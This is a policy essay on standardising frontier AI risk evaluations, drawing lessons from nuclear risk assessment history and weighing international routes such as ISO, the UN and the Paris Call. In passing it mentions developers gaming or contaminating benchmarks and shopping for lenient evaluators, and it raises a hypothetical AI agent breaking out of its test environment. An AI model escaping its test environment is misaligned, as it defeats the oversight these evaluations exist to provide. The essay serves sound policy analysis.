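*Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring and Joe, 2014) describes a 1980s exercise in which European researchers compared how different teams estimated the chance of operators making mistakes at nuclear plants. At first each team chose which mistakes to study, which made the estimates hard to compare. The organisers then gave every team the same mistakes, but the estimates still varied considerably, partly because some teams divided the operators' tasks into more steps than others. In a final round, every team had to use the same steps and the same event tree.

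Teams that split a task into more steps got lower probabilities of error. For example, one analyst might give an operator a 1 in 100 chance of overlooking a leak. Another might split this into missing an alarm and missing a gauge, give each a 1 in 50 chance, and multiply them to get 1 in 2,500. The second figure is too low if a tired operator tends to miss both. Boring and Joe report that the finer analyses did not account well for such links between errors, which made some of the estimates unrealistically low.

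The exercise supports using common methods, but it also shows how they can hide errors. The error here was easier to notice because other teams had worked differently. If a standard had required everyone to use the finest breakdown, the teams might have agreed on a figure that was far too low.

Tests of AI bias already depend heavily on one method. In the six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues analysed, a test called BBQ supplies about 96% of the questions on discriminatory bias. They consider BBQ a high-quality test, but it covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western perspective. A model could do well on BBQ and still treat people unfairly in ways the test does not cover.

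Suppose the design of a test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If every company uses that test, there is a 20% chance that nobody finds the ability. If companies instead use three such tests with unrelated weaknesses, the chance falls to 0.8% (0.2³). Real tests share some weaknesses, so the gain would be smaller, but it could still be large.

Supporters of standards can answer that a required minimum need not prevent providers from using other methods. Every provider could run one common test under fixed conditions, for comparison, and at least one other test of its own choice. The European Commission's text of the Code allows for this, because signatories recognise that a more efficient method deserves consideration for wider use if it achieves equal or better safety.

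In practice, though, companies can easily end up doing only the minimum. If following a standard gives a company a presumption of compliance, the company gains little legally from doing more. The standard would therefore have to require the second method, not just allow it.

The right balance also depends on the decision being made. Jackson and colleagues expect limits that a company commits to in advance to need simpler, more repeatable risk models than open-ended research does. A regulator could therefore prescribe one simple method for deciding whether a model has reached a limit, and let companies choose how to study which safeguards work best.

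### The danger of fixing weak tests

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes advanced AI evaluation as a field with "virtually no established standards of best practice". A standards committee could help establish some, but it could also give a poor test more authority than it deserves.

Prandi and colleagues labelled 9,502 questions as tests of whether a model can process several kinds of input, such as text and images. These make up 81% of the questions they linked to a capability, but most only describe something visual in words. If a standard only required a certain number of questions on each capability, a developer could use such questions to meet it without showing the model a picture.

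A weak test does more damage in a harmonised standard than in one company's framework. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law, so false assurance from a weak test would make enforcement harder as well as mislead the public.

However, refusing to standardise does not improve the tests. Companies would go on using weak ones and could pick whichever made their models look good. If many teams used the same test, they would have more chances to find its faults. This is a good argument for standards on how carefully to run a test, since a rule that testers must repeat each task ten times does some good even if the tasks are mediocre. But it is a poor argument for setting a pass mark, because a pass mark on mediocre tasks can make a dangerous model look safe.

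*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) offers a useful way to sort the candidates for standardisation. It separates problems on which experts lack a scientific or technical consensus, problems where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and problems where experts agree on what to do but organisations do it badly. A standard can help immediately with the third kind, because the committee only has to write down what experts already accept. Where there is no consensus, the committee would have to choose between competing views.

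Publishing a test also encourages developers to train their models for it. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI confirmed it used data from mathematics benchmarks to train GPT-4. OpenAI did so to improve the model, but a developer would have a much stronger motive to train for a test if its right to sell a model depended on the score.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends three remedies: new tasks generated by software, test sets that evaluators keep renewing, and secret questions under strict access controls. A standard could therefore specify the subject, number and difficulty of the questions without publishing them. But outsiders cannot check a secret test for mistakes, so an independent auditor would have to do so.

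New questions stop a model from memorising answers, but a test can still become too easy as models improve. The same work praises FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that experts designed to stay difficult for much longer than ordinary benchmarks. Models had reached 94% on it by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). A standard would therefore need a rule for retiring tests, for instance once leading models score above 80%.

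### Whether standards can keep up

The first European standard written for the AI Act took 41 months from request to legal effect. Lyptus Research found that the length of cyber tasks AI can handle was doubling about every six months. At that rate, task length would grow more than a hundredfold in 41 months.

Standards can be slow to revise even in a mature field. Two American engineering societies published an edition of their standard for nuclear risk assessment in 2009 and replaced it in 2022. In March 2025 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still planning to endorse the new edition.

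In the statement published with the Code, the chairs who drafted it proposed a faster process, in which the Commission would review the Code at regular intervals, such as every two years, so that providers would know when to expect changes. Independent experts and others would contribute, but a review could be less thorough than the original nine months of drafting. The Commission could also make emergency updates that took effect immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases". Between reviews, the AI Office would issue guidance on how to comply in light of new developments.

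A two-year gap between reviews is short for a standard but long for AI. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every six months, it will be 16 times as great by the next review. Emergency updates would have to be frequent to keep up, because developers release more capable models several times a year. Most updates would therefore have to go in the guidance, which would cover the parts that go out of date fastest, such as the tasks and the computing budget. The Code itself could keep the parts that change more slowly, such as the duty to elicit a model's full abilities.

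A standard could use the same division, with the method in its main text and the tasks and budgets in an annex that a small group updates. Frequent changes could disrupt trials already under way, for example if the group changes the tasks when a company is halfway through a four-month trial. The annex would need a transition rule, such as accepting the old tasks for any trial that began before the change.

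Standards bodies can also publish a method without presenting it as settled. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) write in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that ISO and IEC use a "technical specification", a precursor to a full standard, when significant uncertainty remains. The American nuclear societies issue drafts for trial use. Either approach would suit AI tests better than a full standard, as long as regulators do not treat the trial version as proof of safety.

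### How nuclear risk assessment became accepted practice

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic assessment of reactor accidents. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, describes two decades of failed attempts before it. A 1957 government report estimated alarming damage from a worst-case accident but could not give a realistic probability, and some of the experts consulted refused to give any number. In the mid-1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophe at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, recognised that these figures were far too optimistic. It attributed much of the error to the difficulty of estimating failures with a common cause, such as two pumps that break because the same crew maintained them badly.

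The 1975 study was carried out by more than 50 people led by MIT professor Norman Rasmussen. They used fault trees and event trees to combine the probabilities of individual failures, but examined only two reactors. In September 1978 a panel of seven experts praised the methods but found that the executive summary claimed far too much and that the team had underestimated its uncertainties. The panel also criticised how the team had treated fires, earthquakes and human error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) calls the episode a public humiliation.

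Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a stuck valve and partly melted. The study had warned that small losses of coolant mattered more than people thought, but it had not predicted this particular sequence, in which operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed. Even so, the accident restored the study's credibility, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

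Researchers spent part of the following decade comparing methods. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes how ten teams analysed the same German reactor's backup water supply. The organisers wanted to learn how uncertain the results were and eventually to agree on common procedures.

Regulators moved slowly as well. In 1988 the NRC asked operators to look for weaknesses at each plant. A 1990 study of five plants used more than 15 years of new data. In 1995 the agency adopted a policy of using probabilistic assessment more widely, as far as methods and data allowed. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its *Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (2002) in April 2002, more than 26 years after the original study. The NRC published its guide to judging the quality of such assessments in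 2004.

People who want to wait can point out that the standard followed long experience, and that figures presented with too much confidence nearly discredited a good method. People who want to start now can point out that the 1975 study identified a total loss of power at a plant as an important danger, but the NRC had no rule on it until 1988. The study's findings about which accidents mattered were useful long before anyone could rely on its estimates of overall risk.

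The history also offers some evidence of lock-in. Many NRC rules date from before the agency used numerical estimates of risk. The NRC explains that it cannot replace them quickly, so it keeps them in force while it develops newer ones. An AI regulator that wrote today's benchmarks into binding rules could have the same difficulty, with much less time to solve it.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Classical methods assume that engineers can list in advance how a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this assumption is a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings and can make mistakes that look like correct answers. Reactors also run for decades, so 15 years of records still applied to the plants in use. A developer may replace a model within months, and test results for the old one may not apply to the new one.

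The Three Mile Island accident restored the nuclear study's credibility by giving experts a real event to compare with it, and the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. This is the least helpful part of the precedent for AI, because nobody can count on an AI catastrophe being so limited.

AI assessors can still compare methods in the same way. The AI Office could give ten teams the same model and risk scenario, ask each for an estimate, and publish the reasons for the differences. This might take months rather than years, and a committee would then know which methodological choices most needed a common rule.

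### What to standardise first

A process standard, such as one for management systems, sets out steps to follow, while a prescriptive standard also fixes the test method and the threshold. Pouget and Zuhdi's example of a prescriptive standard is the EU rules on diagnostic tests for infections such as HIV. These rules specify how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople run them, what to measure and which thresholds the test must exceed. A committee can be that precise because a laboratory can establish by other means whether a blood sample contains the virus, but nobody has an equivalent way to establish how much risk an AI model poses.

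Process standards last longer but don't specify how well the work must be done. IEC 61508, a standard for the safety of electronic systems, takes a middle course. It defines four levels according to how dangerous a failure would be, and lists measures for each. An AI standard could set minimum rigour in the same way. At a low risk tier it might require 10 attempts at each task, and at a high tier it might require 100 attempts, outside evaluators and a serious effort to defeat the safeguards. People could dispute the numbers, but companies would know what to do and inspectors could check whether they had done it.

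Terminology needs less work, though some important terms are still unsettled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that a RAND paper counts any improvement in human performance from AI as uplift, whereas the British institute defines uplift studies in terms of harmful tasks carried out by bad actors. A trial in which AI helped students pass a chemistry exam would count only under the first definition. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) provides definitions for use in standards, along with a catalogue of risk sources and ways to manage them.

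Reporting templates are the most promising candidate for standardising now, because they remain useful when the tests change. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes one for chemical and biological tests. To meet the minimum on one criterion, a developer must state which results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it committed to this interpretation before testing, publicly or with a credible third party. Suppose a company publicly commits before testing to the interpretation that a score above 30% means the model has reached a risk tier. If the model then scores 34%, the company cannot easily argue that the tasks were too easy to count.

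Risk models could also share components. Jackson and colleagues suggest standard lists of attackers' steps, recurring risk factors and common sections of the diagrams. Two assessors could then define "gains access by email" the same way and disagree only about its probability, which would make their estimates much easier to compare.

| What to standardise | How ready it is | Who proposes or has drafted it |
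|---|---|---|
| Terms | Mostly ready; "uplift" and some others need a decision | *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* |
| Reporting templates | Ready for chemical and biological tests; adaptable to other risks | *STREAM (ChemBio)*; Jackson and colleagues |
| Minimum rigour | Principles ready; exact numbers still disputed | The Code's Appendix 3; for trials, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* |
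| Shared components of risk models | A good basis for cyberattacks; none for the other specified risks | Jackson and colleagues |
| Test suites | Suitable for trial use, with regular replacement | *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* favours renewable tests |
| Numerical thresholds | Not ready as limits on acceptable risk | The Berkeley team in Tech Policy Press wants criteria for unacceptable risk |

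Thresholds raise the question of who has the authority to set them, as well as what evidence supports them. Pouget and Zuhdi found that the people writing European standards were reluctant to set limits for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital-rights groups agreed that such decisions should be made through the democratic process. The same objection applies to deciding how large a chance of a biological attack is acceptable.

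Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission could decide, for example, that a consistent 20% gap between groups' scores in a job evaluation system requires further investigation. Such a threshold needs less evidence to justify than a limit on acceptable risk, because setting it too low leads to an extra study rather than a banned product. For a general-purpose model, a standard could similarly set the score at which a developer must commission an independent uplift trial.

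## Whether the standards should be international, and who should write them

Developers usually release a model in many countries at once. If each country chose its own tasks and its own score for triggering an uplift trial, a developer would have to run several versions of much the same test before one release.

### What countries gain from a shared method

If five countries each required their own €2 million trial (an invented figure), a developer would pay €10 million. With one common method, it would pay €2 million, and the specialists who would have run the other four trials could test something else. Freeing the specialists may matter more than the money, because so few people are qualified to do this work.

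Since 1981, an OECD agreement has required participating governments to accept chemical safety studies from one another's countries if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its rules on good laboratory practice. Each government still decides whether the chemical is safe enough to sell. Governments could likewise share AI test results but set their own limits. If a common trial found that a model doubled novices' success at a laboratory task, a country with a limit of 1.5 times might demand stronger safeguards and a country with a limit of 3 times might not, but neither would have to repeat the trial.

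Common rules would also give developers less reason to move to countries with lax ones. This argument is fairly weak for models placed on the EU market, because the AI Act applies to the provider wherever it is based. It is stronger for models that a company uses only internally, and for models whose weights anyone can download, since a release in the least strict country reaches every other country too. To stop developers from taking advantage of lax rules, countries need to share minimum rules and be willing to enforce them, but it matters much less whether they all measure risk in exactly the same way.

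Countries without their own evaluators have the most to gain from international standards. Participants at a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in the Global South, and for regional pools of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A government can use another country's results without adopting its methods, but it has to know how far those results apply at home. In the government institutes' joint tests, AI agents behaved differently in different languages, so a government in East Africa can learn only part of what it needs to know from a test in English.

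| Benefit | What countries have to share |
|---|---|
| One test accepted in several countries | The test method, or trust in each other's evaluators; limits can differ |
| Comparison of models from different countries | The test method |
| Less reason to move to lax countries | A minimum level of protection, and enforcement |
| Help for countries without evaluators | Results, with enough detail to judge whether they apply locally |
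| Early warning of incidents | Definitions and a channel for reports |

### Accepting each other's assessments

Governments can avoid much of the duplicated work without agreeing on a common standard by signing mutual recognition agreements, in which they accept assessments carried out in each other's countries. Most such agreements are modest. A 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, for example, lets American laboratories test some products, such as telecommunications equipment, against European rules, and lets European laboratories test against American ones. Under a more ambitious agreement, each side would accept the other's rules as good enough.

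A modest agreement would suit AI better. Under it, an American evaluator could test a model for manipulation as the Code requires, and the AI Office would accept the result. If the EU instead accepted an assessment made under California's rules, it would get no evidence about manipulation, because California's law does not cover it.

Either kind of agreement lets developers look for the most lenient evaluator. Suppose five countries recognise each other's evaluators, and each evaluator independently has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability. A developer that tries them one after another has a 41% chance of finding one that misses it (1 − 0.9^5). Governments could prevent most of this by requiring developers to declare every assessment they commission, including any they abandon.

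### What trade rules require

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical rules for products on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim such as safety. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, links the EU's standards system to its WTO commitments. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2025) wants European standards to stay aligned with international ones, which it says keeps European industry at the forefront of technology.

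These rules have had little effect on AI risk assessment so far. The agreement covers goods, but most people use advanced models as an online service, and the separate agreement on services has weaker provisions on standards. Governments also have no international test to adopt for any of the Code's four specified risks. If ISO and IEC published a weak test, governments with stricter rules might have to explain why it was not enough.

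The European Commission has already had to justify its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it says that the standard and the AI Act have fundamentally different concepts of risk. Risk in the Act concerns harm, whereas in ISO's management standards it is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes missed sales targets and can include better results than expected.

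### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Governments agree most about physical catastrophes. Both the EU's Code and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, guidance published in September 2025, cover the risks of AI helping with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and of humans losing control of AI. Any government would consider a terrorist attack with a pathogen harmful, so a common test is at least conceivable.

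Countries will find it much harder to agree on how to test for manipulation. China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, sets a test size and a pass mark, which the European and international documents do not. It requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. But its list of unacceptable content starts with violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the political system. A chatbot that wrote a persuasive speech for an opposition movement could therefore fail in China for an answer that most European governments would consider legitimate political speech. Passing is also no evidence that a model cannot help with a cyberattack, because the standard mainly tests the content of a model's answers rather than its capabilities.

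A common test could measure how much a model changes people's minds and how often it deceives them to do so. Each government could then decide which cases are harmful, which would avoid a vote on political values. But a government that runs propaganda campaigns could use the same results to choose the most persuasive model, so evaluators might have to restrict access to the detailed scores.

Some critics object to any technical standard on fundamental rights, even a purely European one. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asks the EU in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) to bar the use of standards to define fundamental rights or ethical values. The objection is stronger at the international level, because ISO's members do not share a charter of rights and a court that interprets it, as EU countries do. An international standard could still specify how to count, by sex or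 age, the applicants a recruitment system rejects, and leave each country's law to determine what difference is unlawful.

### Secret tests and weak compromises

Governments cannot share every test, since questions about weapons may be classified or help an attacker. If each country keeps its own secret questions under a common standard, its evaluators should report how human experts did on them, so that scores can be compared across countries. If trained virologists answer 40% of one country's questions correctly and 80% of another's, a model that scores 60% on both tests did better than the virologists on the first and worse on the second.

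International standards may also end up only as strict as the least willing countries will accept. ISO and IEC approve a standard if, excluding abstentions, at least two thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries vote and 8 object, the draft fails even though 73% support it. The easiest way to win over a few of the objectors is usually to remove the clause they dislike.

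Some evidence suggests that general texts pass more easily. ETUC reports that European standards bodies voted 21 to 0, with 5 abstentions, to accept a proposal to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. EN 18286, which the committee wrote for the AI Act's stricter rules, failed its first vote. The comparison is rough, because the 21 votes were for adopting a finished text that nobody intended to use as proof of compliance.

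A low international minimum does little damage if countries remain free to go further. It becomes a problem if regulators treat it as sufficient, or if companies use it to argue that stricter national rules are a trade barrier.

### What the United States and China want

American companies make the most advanced models, and Chinese companies make the best models with downloadable weights, so a standard that neither government supports would have limited reach. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A year later Trump met leading executives, and they signed an agreement that relies mostly on companies regulating themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

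The American government objects to foreign or international control rather than to testing itself, since it has its own scheme for examining models before release. It may therefore accept a shared way of measuring cyber capabilities more readily than an international body with the power to inspect American companies.

China supports international rules in principle, but wants them to come from organisations in which it has a lot of influence. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports work on standards through ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. At the same time, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to host it in Shanghai.

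Both countries already take part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. This gives the committee a practical advantage over most of the newer proposals, although taking part does not commit either government to using the committee's standards.

### The Ombudsman's case

Standards bodies are private organisations, and the public has little access to their drafting. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees the AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and asked for a better balance of interests on the committee. It also wanted the public to know which organisations the experts work for and which clients the consultants represent, and to be able to read minutes and working documents.

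The group had already asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations. The Commission, which checks the draft standards against the law, replied that it did not have them because the online platform of JTC 21, the committee that drafts the standards, shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The CEN and CENELEC code of conduct also bars participants who pass on unofficial information from naming other participants or their employers without consent.

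In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cites a 2025 survey of the committee's members, which found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is the best available evidence against the claim that industry dominates, but it is not strong. According to ETUC, the committee published the full results internally and planned a synthesis for its public newsletter. The "independents" could also include consultants with corporate clients.

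A count of experts also does not measure how much work each one does. Suppose a committee has 10 company employees who each spend eight days a month on a standard, and 12 other experts who each spend two. The other experts are a majority, but they do only 24 of the 104 days of work, or 23%.

The Commission defends industry's large role, arguing that companies have much of the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. It also rejects the conflict-of-interest rules that it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but it does not explain why the public cannot know who employs the experts, since disclosure would not exclude anyone. The Commission says only that someone would first have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

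CEN and CENELEC reply that they have done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards. They point to a dedicated website, an inclusiveness newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and the public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national standards body. But the enquiry comes after the committee has made most of its choices, so a trade union that first sees a clause then has to persuade the committee to reopen it.

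In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the European Commission that important questions about transparency remained. According to her office's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but the Court has not decided whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants. The Commission had argued that it does not, because a draft has no legal effect and disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

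Anjinho closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration. According to the summary of the decision in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

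The Ombudsman cleared the Commission's conduct but did not settle whether the committee is balanced. The Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC and cannot force the Commission to follow the suggestions.

### Who can afford to take part

EU law gives some groups outside big business a formal place in European standards work. Four organisations, one each for small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, follow the AI committee's work, and the EU partly funds them. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the risk management standard. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC, the trade union confederation, has led the task group on inclusiveness since the group's creation in January 2023.

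The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and ANEC €1.37 million for all their standards work, not only on AI. If a full-time expert costs €120,000 a year with travel, ETUC's grant pays for about three people to cover every European standard that affects workers, while a large AI developer could assign that many to a single draft.

The Commission acknowledges that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of specialist skills still hold these organisations back, and that they have difficulty contributing to international standards. EU law does not guarantee them a place at ISO or IEC. International meetings can also be further away. In autumn 2025, the European committee met in Copenhagen and the ISO and IEC committee met in Sydney. Canada has asked the international committee to make it easier for new members to join, and the committee surveyed its members on the subject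 that year. Moving the work from European to international bodies would probably make it harder for unions and consumer groups to influence the standards, unless somebody paid for them to attend.

The EU may change its rules for writing standards. At the end of 2025 the Commission was considering a minimum level of participation for groups that represent society, stronger voting rights for them and more openness about who takes part. KAN (2025), a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, welcomed all three ideas. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has since proposed a new regulation to replace the current law on European standards.

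The Commission could also write technical rules itself, since the AI Act allows it to issue "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. This would make a public institution responsible for the text, but the Commission would still need outside experts. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to issue them but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

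### The routes on offer

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal also signed by the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 18 other countries. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

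The number of countries behind the appeal rose to 21 within a day (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026) and to 26 by 25 September (Perspektif, *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı*, 2026). The United States and China were not among them. An institution of this kind could convene states only if it knew that a model had crossed a threshold, and most of the companies that could report this are in those two countries. Until their governments agree to verification, the institution would have to rely on what companies disclosed voluntarily or what the EU learned through the AI Act.

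UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global AI risk management framework within a year, with independent oversight, at the Barbados summit on 23 November. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. A new UN scientific panel would give countries the same evidence.

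A year is a very short time for technical work, since the first European standard for the AI Act took 41 months to gain legal effect. By the end of 2027, UN members might agree on a common form for reporting incidents, or on a list of risks that every developer must test for, but they are unlikely to agree on the tests themselves.

The Paris Call of 9 November involves companies directly. Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, reports that the participants pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, six countries and ten companies signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Sharing warnings requires far less agreement than adopting a common test. If one company warns that an agent has broken out of its test environment, others can check their own the same week, even if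 they all measure risk differently.

| Route | Who takes part | What it could realistically produce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, including the American and Chinese ones | Terms and reporting formats; later, test methods | Slow; needs very broad support; costly for civil society |
| Network of government AI institutes | Governments including Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China | Test methods, including partly secret ones | Cannot require anyone to use them |
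| Institution in the Finnish and Norwegian appeal | 26 countries by 25 September | A forum for emergencies; verification if states consent | Exists only as an idea; no American or Chinese support |
| UN framework | All UN members | Minimum commitments; a common incident form | American opposition; a one-year deadline |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Shared warnings | No deadlines or common limits on risk |

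The institutes' network is best placed to write test methods. Its members have already run the same tests and traced why their results differed, and government evaluators can handle classified questions that a standards committee cannot. But the United States missed the network's third exercise, and without American participation the network would lose much of its influence on the companies that matter most. The network would also have to publish its methods and say who wrote them, or it would face the same complaint as JTC 21. ISO and IEC could later turn the methods that have worked into formal standards, which would give Chinese experts a say.

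Both groups would still have to leave limits on acceptable risk to elected governments.
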